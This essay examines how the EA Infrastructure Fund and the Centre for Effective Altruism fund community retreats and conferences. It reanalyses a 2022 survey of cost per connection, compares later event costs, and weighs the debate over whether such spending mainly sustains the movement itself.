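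EAIF still funded some of this work. From mid-June 2023 to March 2024, it gave $312,304, or 23% of its spending, to groups with a particular focus, such as policy or rationality. For all of 2024, Besceli (2025) put community building for particular causes or careers at 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the categories are defined differently and the periods overlap by three months. Besceli said the 2025 breakdown was similar. If so, EAIF would have spent about $170,000 on this work across all causes that year, including salaries.

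In January 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said that its groups team did not "at this time" give AI safety groups Group Support Funding for their running costs. A university's effective altruism group could therefore ask CEA to pay for a retreat about AI safety, but its AI safety group could not. This is strange if both would have invited the same students, though CEA may have wanted to avoid paying for a field that had other funders.

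One of these was the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund has since replaced. The older fund had given $8,000 for academic and technical AI safety events in London in spring 2023, before EAIF changed its strategy. Another possible funder is the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund and supports programmes that bring new people into AI safety research.

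Secondhand descriptions could easily mislead applicants. Granted AI's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for AI Safety and Community Building Projects*, a listing on a grant-search website, describes AI safety as one of EAIF's primary focuses and invites applications for field-building. An organiser who relied on it might spend days writing a proposal that EAIF had become less likely to fund.

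### Events since 2024, and the missing total

Apart from EA Sweden's conference and the Dutch rationality workshops, the most relevant recent example is a "multinational strategic retreat for high-impact community builders". EAIF included it in a short list of projects it had supported, which Granted AI copied from the fund's page. The list doesn't include the grant amount, the organiser or what the community builders did differently afterwards. It also has no date, so the retreat may be older than 2024.

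EA Funds also features five EAIF grants "with outstanding outcomes", four from the second half of 2024 and one from 2023. They paid for a podcast, an Australian chief executive, a mental health programme, work on extreme pain and a Polish fundraising website. None was for a retreat or conference. Five grants are too few to prove that events do worse, but the list would have been a good place to feature a very successful retreat.

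EAIF doesn't publish a total for events because it sorts grants by the kind of project they support. Zhang and colleagues put the Swedish conference under effective altruism groups. A rationality group's workshop would go under related groups, and money to attend a conference under individual funding. The shared office in Amsterdam had hosted 16 events, but its grant counted as infrastructure. When a grant fitted several categories, Zhang and colleagues used their judgement. Their published breakdown also adds up to about $90,000 less than the total they gave, so even careful sorting of the categories would leave some money unaccounted for.

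Besceli's figures for 2024 imply a rough upper limit on event spending of $885,484, or 62% of the fund's spending. This assumes that every dollar for groups, cause-specific community building, other services and individuals went to events. The true figure was certainly far lower, since those categories also paid for salaries and offices. EAIF could calculate it by marking which grants paid for an event and estimating the share of each budget that the event used.

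## What surveys and cost estimates show about retreats and conferences

The most detailed comparison of retreats with conferences is *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023), by CEA's Ollie Base. It compares seven retreats with five EAGx conferences, all from the second half of 2022 and funded by CEA rather than EAIF. EAIF has published nothing similar, so anyone judging its retreats has to reason from other funders' events.

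Base surveyed attendees in February and March 2023, three to eight months after they had attended, and received about 500 answers. He used three measures:

- connections, meaning people whom the attendee now felt comfortable asking for a favour
- "impactful" connections, who might speed the attendee towards useful work, for example by leading to a job
- "impact points", which Base awarded after reading what attendees wrote about the value they had got

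Meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take a cause or opportunity more seriously earned the minimum of 1 point, and meeting a future collaborator earned 5. Shifting focus to one of the movement's causes earned 10, getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an effective altruism organisation earned 20, and starting a project earned the maximum of 50. Base then lowered each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event.

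He also adjusted for what would have happened without CEA's support. After asking organisers what they would have done, he estimated that 16% of the value of the EAGx conferences and 35% of the value of the retreats would have come about anyway.

The conferences cost $3.14 million for 3,568 people, or $880 each, including staff and organisers' time. The retreats cost $203,000 for 129 people, or $1,573 each. People made about as many connections at either kind of event, 7.1 on average at EAGx and 6.8 at retreats. After the adjustment, the costs were:

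| Measure | Cost at EAGx | Cost at retreats | EAGx advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 times |
| One impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 times |
| One impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 times |

Base's best guess was that EAGx was 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 3. He was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective. The retreats cost 1.8 times as much per person, so their higher cost explains nearly all of the estimated difference.

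The sample was not well suited to judging student retreats. Five of the seven retreats were for group organisers, and much of the benefit of training an organiser might reach the group's members later, which this survey would miss. Only about a tenth of the responses came from retreats. Roughly 50 of the 129 retreat attendees replied, compared with about 450 of the 3,568 EAGx attendees. If people who gained a lot were more likely to reply, the survey would have overstated the benefits of EAGx more than those of retreats, because a smaller share of EAGx attendees replied.

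### Why EAIF should not copy the adjustment

CEA wanted to know what its own money had added. If EAIF would have paid for a retreat had CEA turned it down, CEA's grant achieved less than it seemed to, and Base was right to discount it. But EAIF can't discount its own grant by counting itself as the other funder. If two funders each reject a retreat because they expect the other to pay, the retreat doesn't happen.

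Base warned other funders about this, and calculated that the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.5 if every event was equally likely to go ahead without CEA. For EAIF, the adjustment might now raise the ratio instead, at least for more expensive retreats. CEA still pays for cheap group retreats through Group Support Funding, but its events team no longer makes grants, so more expensive retreats have one fewer possible funder. But CEA would probably still fund an EAGx that EAIF turned down.

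### High scores and online attendees

A commenter suggested checking whether the result depended on the 50-point scale. Base recalculated with scores capped at 5, which changed 18 answers. The cost per point became $1,639 at EAGx and $1,724 at retreats, so EAGx's advantage shrank from 40% to about 5%. He thought the remaining difference was probably not significant, though he still wanted to give jobs and new projects a lot of weight.

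All 18 answers came from EAGx attendees, but the survey was too small to show whether retreats lead to fewer of these rare, very good outcomes. The 18 were only 4% of about 450 EAGx attendees. At that rate, 50 retreat attendees would give two such answers on average, with about a 13% chance of none.

Combining the cap with the previous point reverses the result on this measure. Without the adjustment for other funders, the retreats come out perhaps 10% to 20% cheaper per capped point. (The exact figure depends on how the adjustment varied between events.)

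The $880 figure also seems to include online attendees. Base listed five in-person conferences, but his averages fit six events, including the online EAGxVirtual. In-person attendees made 7.8 connections on average and online attendees made 3.7. Five conferences at 7.8 and one at 3.7 average 7.1, which is the number he used for EAGx, and the same calculation matches his figure for impactful connections. Judging from his totals, roughly 800 to 1,200 of the 3,568 attendees were probably online.

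Online places cost about $50 to $80 each, so excluding them removes many attendees but little of the cost. The in-person conferences then cost about $1,100 to $1,300 per person, and the retreats cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much, rather than 1.8 times. In-person attendees also made more connections, which restores part of EAGx's lead on cost per connection. With both corrections, a connection made at a retreat still cost 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as one made at EAGx. The two were about level on impact points, even with the high scores included.

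So Base's conclusion mostly holds for connections, at 2022 prices. It is much weaker for the outcomes that connections are supposed to lead to.

### Retreats and conferences both became cheaper

The 2022 retreats were unusually expensive. A commenter from EA Netherlands told Base that the dearest of its first three retreats had cost €260 per person, excluding the organisers' time, and that attendees at its four retreats made 4.6 connections on average. Base agreed that his sample was at the expensive end, partly because some retreats were longer and paid for travel. (The Maine camp that EAIF approved, at $5,000 per student, was in another class altogether.)

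Meanwhile, CEA's groups team was funding far cheaper retreats through Group Support Funding. Farestvedt (2024) studied 15 of them during an internship at CEA, in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*. The median university retreat had 15 attendees and $2,061 of funding, and the median city or national retreat had 29 attendees and $6,202. Dividing median funding by median attendance gives about $137 per person for university retreats and $214 for city or national ones.

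These numbers are rough. They cover only what CEA paid, and 40% of the retreats also charged a fee, which averaged about $45. In the city and national figures, either Farestvedt's average grant of $2,755 or the median of $6,202 must be wrong, because with that median the larger half of the grants alone would bring the average above $3,100. Even a large error would leave these retreats several times cheaper than the ones Base studied.

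Conferences had been getting cheaper too. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) estimated that EA Global cost $1,500 to $2,500 per person in 2022 and 2023, excluding staff and other overheads, which would add about 25%. CEA then cut the weekend dinners, dropped a stage in Boston and more than halved its spending on the London venue and catering, according to its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024). Harling (2025) reported in *A reflection on EA Global London* that costs fell further at the largest EA Global so far, which had 1,596 attendees.

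*EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reports that the conference cost one third less than the previous year's Dutch conference. EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective* reports that €3,978 in fees covered 9.9% of the one-day summit's expenses, which implies a total cost of about €40,000 for 217 participants.

| Event | Date | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, average | 2023 | $1,900 after attendees' payments |
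| EA Global, average | 2024 | $1,300 after attendees' payments |
| EA Global London | June 2025 | $850 after attendees' payments |
| EAGx, in-person average | 2023 | $845 after attendees' payments |
| EAGx, in-person average | 2024 | $580 after attendees' payments |
| EAGxAmsterdam | December 2025 | €387 |
| EA Summit Paris | September 2025 | About €185 |
| Retreats in Base's study | Late 2022 | $1,573 |
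| Group Support Funding, university retreats | Studied in 2024 | About $137 from CEA |
| Group Support Funding, city and national retreats | Studied in 2024 | About $214 from CEA |

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that all three EA Global conferences in 2025 cost CEA less per attendee than the year before. It also reported that the summits cost about the same per person as in 2024, even though CEA held three times as many.

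The average EAGx attendee in 2024 made about nine connections, at a cost of roughly $64 per connection. A retreat costing $137 per person would match that if each person made just over two connections, and one costing $214 would need between three and four. This seems achievable given the Dutch retreats' average of 4.6, although many people at a group's retreat already know one another. But the Dutch retreats, at up to €57 per connection, look more expensive than EAGxAmsterdam, at about €39. Whether retreats or conferences cost less per connection now depends on which ones are compared, and cannot be judged from 2022 prices.

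### The 2025 argument about community retreats

In December 2025, *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, a post on a blog about field and community building, drew a stronger conclusion from Base's study. It argued that a group that can run only one event a year should choose a one-day summit, because a typical retreat serves about 20 people, often with subsidised food, lodging and travel. Only a couple of people at each retreat are likely to be committed and skilled enough to move into a high-impact job. Local groups also can't be very selective, since turning away their own members would be awkward.

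Commenters replied that the post relied on an outdated price. One had organised a retreat for 65 people in France that year for €156 each, including the organiser's time. The Paris summit, held the same year, cost more, at about €185 per person for a single day, excluding some of the staff time.

They served different people, though. The organisers didn't know half of the summit's participants, and EA France designed the day to introduce ideas rather than to help people network. A retreat for existing members can't introduce those ideas to newcomers.

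Base agreed in the discussion that retreats can be much cheaper than the ones in his sample, and attributed the difference to high spending in 2022. He added that conferences can be cheaper too, so a fair comparison has to adjust the costs of both. He still thought people gained about as much from larger events, and favoured those when the aim is to help many people the organisers don't know well. For a small group whose needs the organisers do know, he called retreats "definitely a useful intervention".

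Another commenter objected to choosing between retreats and conferences. For example, someone who has just finished an intro fellowship and feels like an impostor could meet people at a conference who might help them find a job, but they would be too nervous to approach anyone senior. A retreat could give them friends and confidence but no job leads. Attending both might change their career, even though either event alone would achieve little. If this is common, a group that can run two events should hold one of each.

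The post's author answered that few people at any retreat fit this description, that there are cheaper ways to support those who do, and that most groups can't afford both events. The only data on how the two interact comes from EA France, which saw slightly fewer applications for its national retreat, held six weeks after the summit, and guessed that the events were too close together. This is some evidence about scheduling, but little about whether a retreat makes a later conference more useful.

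Farestvedt's interviews support the claim that retreats offer something different. Attendees most often mentioned deeper connections with people they had already met, and Farestvedt thinks these friendships keep people in the group long enough to do something useful. The study also records concrete results, including a hire at an AI safety organisation and a new AI safety group. But organisers usually collected feedback on the last day, when people were tired, happy and about to leave new friends, which may have affected their answers.

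The commenter who described the nervous graduate also proposed a randomised trial. Organisers would reject applicants who were unlikely to benefit, then admit people at random from the rest. Pooling several Group Support Funding retreats would provide a larger sample, and following everyone afterwards would show what the retreats did and whether they helped people get more out of conferences. The post's author liked the idea but doubted there would be enough people. The commenter agreed, but thought suggestive evidence would be better than none.

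The number of people a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose 5% of people turned away from a retreat change careers within a year, and attending doubles this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, or enough attendees to fill about 29 university retreats, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial instead measured applications for career advice, and attending raised the rate from 20% to 40%, it would need about 80 people in each group, or six retreats. The second trial looks feasible. An effect of that size is believable, since 7 of 16 attendees at two of the retreats Farestvedt studied applied for a call with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

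Finding enough applicants may be harder than finding enough retreats. University groups generally welcome all their active members, but half of those members would have to stay at home. A programme like Leaf, which had 755 applicants for its 2023 residential, is a much better candidate.

### Whether the money mainly sustains the community

All these comparisons assume that drawing people further into the movement does some good. Jacob Davis disputes this in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He argues that most of the movement's money now supports an insular subculture around the technology industry, and that AI safety money in particular circulates within a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. His main evidence is that Coefficient Giving gave nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants to work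 on long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million to global health and development.

Those figures divide grants by cause, so they don't show how much was spent on sustaining the community. AI safety research may be a poor use of money without being a perk for people in the community. The $2.8 million EAIF expected to give in 2025 is also only about 0.3% of Coefficient Giving's total.

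The objection fits the evidence about events better. Base's scoring gave 20 points for a job at an effective altruism organisation, regardless of what that organisation achieved. In one of his highest-scoring stories, an attendee met someone at an event and applied for a grant on the recommendation of that person, who then evaluated the grant. Base counted this as a success, and it may have been one, but it also illustrates Davis's objection well.

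Two defences of the movement appeared shortly before Davis's article. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, pointed to $1.4 billion directed to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cited the same estimate of lives. These figures are a good answer to the charge that the movement helps only itself, but they don't show that retreats or conferences contributed much to the donations.

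A better defence of events is to count their benefits outside the community, such as donations. At EAGxAmsterdam, Herbert recorded 26 people pledging to give away 10% of their income and another 31 making trial pledges. If the 26 earn €40,000 on average and keep their pledges, they will give €104,000 a year. The conference cost about €200,000, so it would pay for itself in about two years if none of them would have given otherwise, or in about eight if the event deserves a quarter of the credit. At EA Global London in 2024, an attendee met a donor who gave about $35,000 to the attendee's farmed animal charity. The attendee estimated a 5% chance of meeting that donor otherwise. CEA chose this story from follow-up surveys that only 5% to 10% of attendees answer, so it shows that such donations can happen but not how often they do.

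Career changes are harder to credit to an event. Li and colleagues counted about 2,700 people who had taken part in CEA's programmes in the previous three years and held a high-impact job in 2025. They did not claim that CEA caused the career changes.

Counting connections can't settle the dispute with Davis, because the members of an insular club would all feel comfortable asking one another for favours, so the club would score very well. A connection also counts the same whether it leads to a malaria donation or to an invitation to another retreat.

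CEA doesn't choose events on cost per connection alone either. EA Global attendees made about 27,000 connections in 2024, at roughly $138 each, twice the EAGx cost, and CEA still chose to expand EA Global. If it went by cost per connection alone, it would move nearly everything online, where a connection cost about $20 or less in 2022. Connections still affect how events are planned, though. The organisers of EAGxNYC, a 2023 conference in New York, called them one of CEA's primary metrics and largely planned for potentially impactful connections. In the discussion of *How much do EAGs cost and why*, a CEA staff member said that CEA should in theory aim for changes of plan per dollar, weighted by their impact, but in practice mostly tracked connections, attendance and other things that are easy to measure.

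A survey published in July 2024, which cites Base's study, compared EAGx attendees with a control group and found no difference in behaviour or attitudes after six months. If a few attendees account for most of an event's value, as Base suspected, a survey could easily miss them. But the typical attendee seems to have carried on much as before, despite meeting seven or more new people they could ask for a favour.
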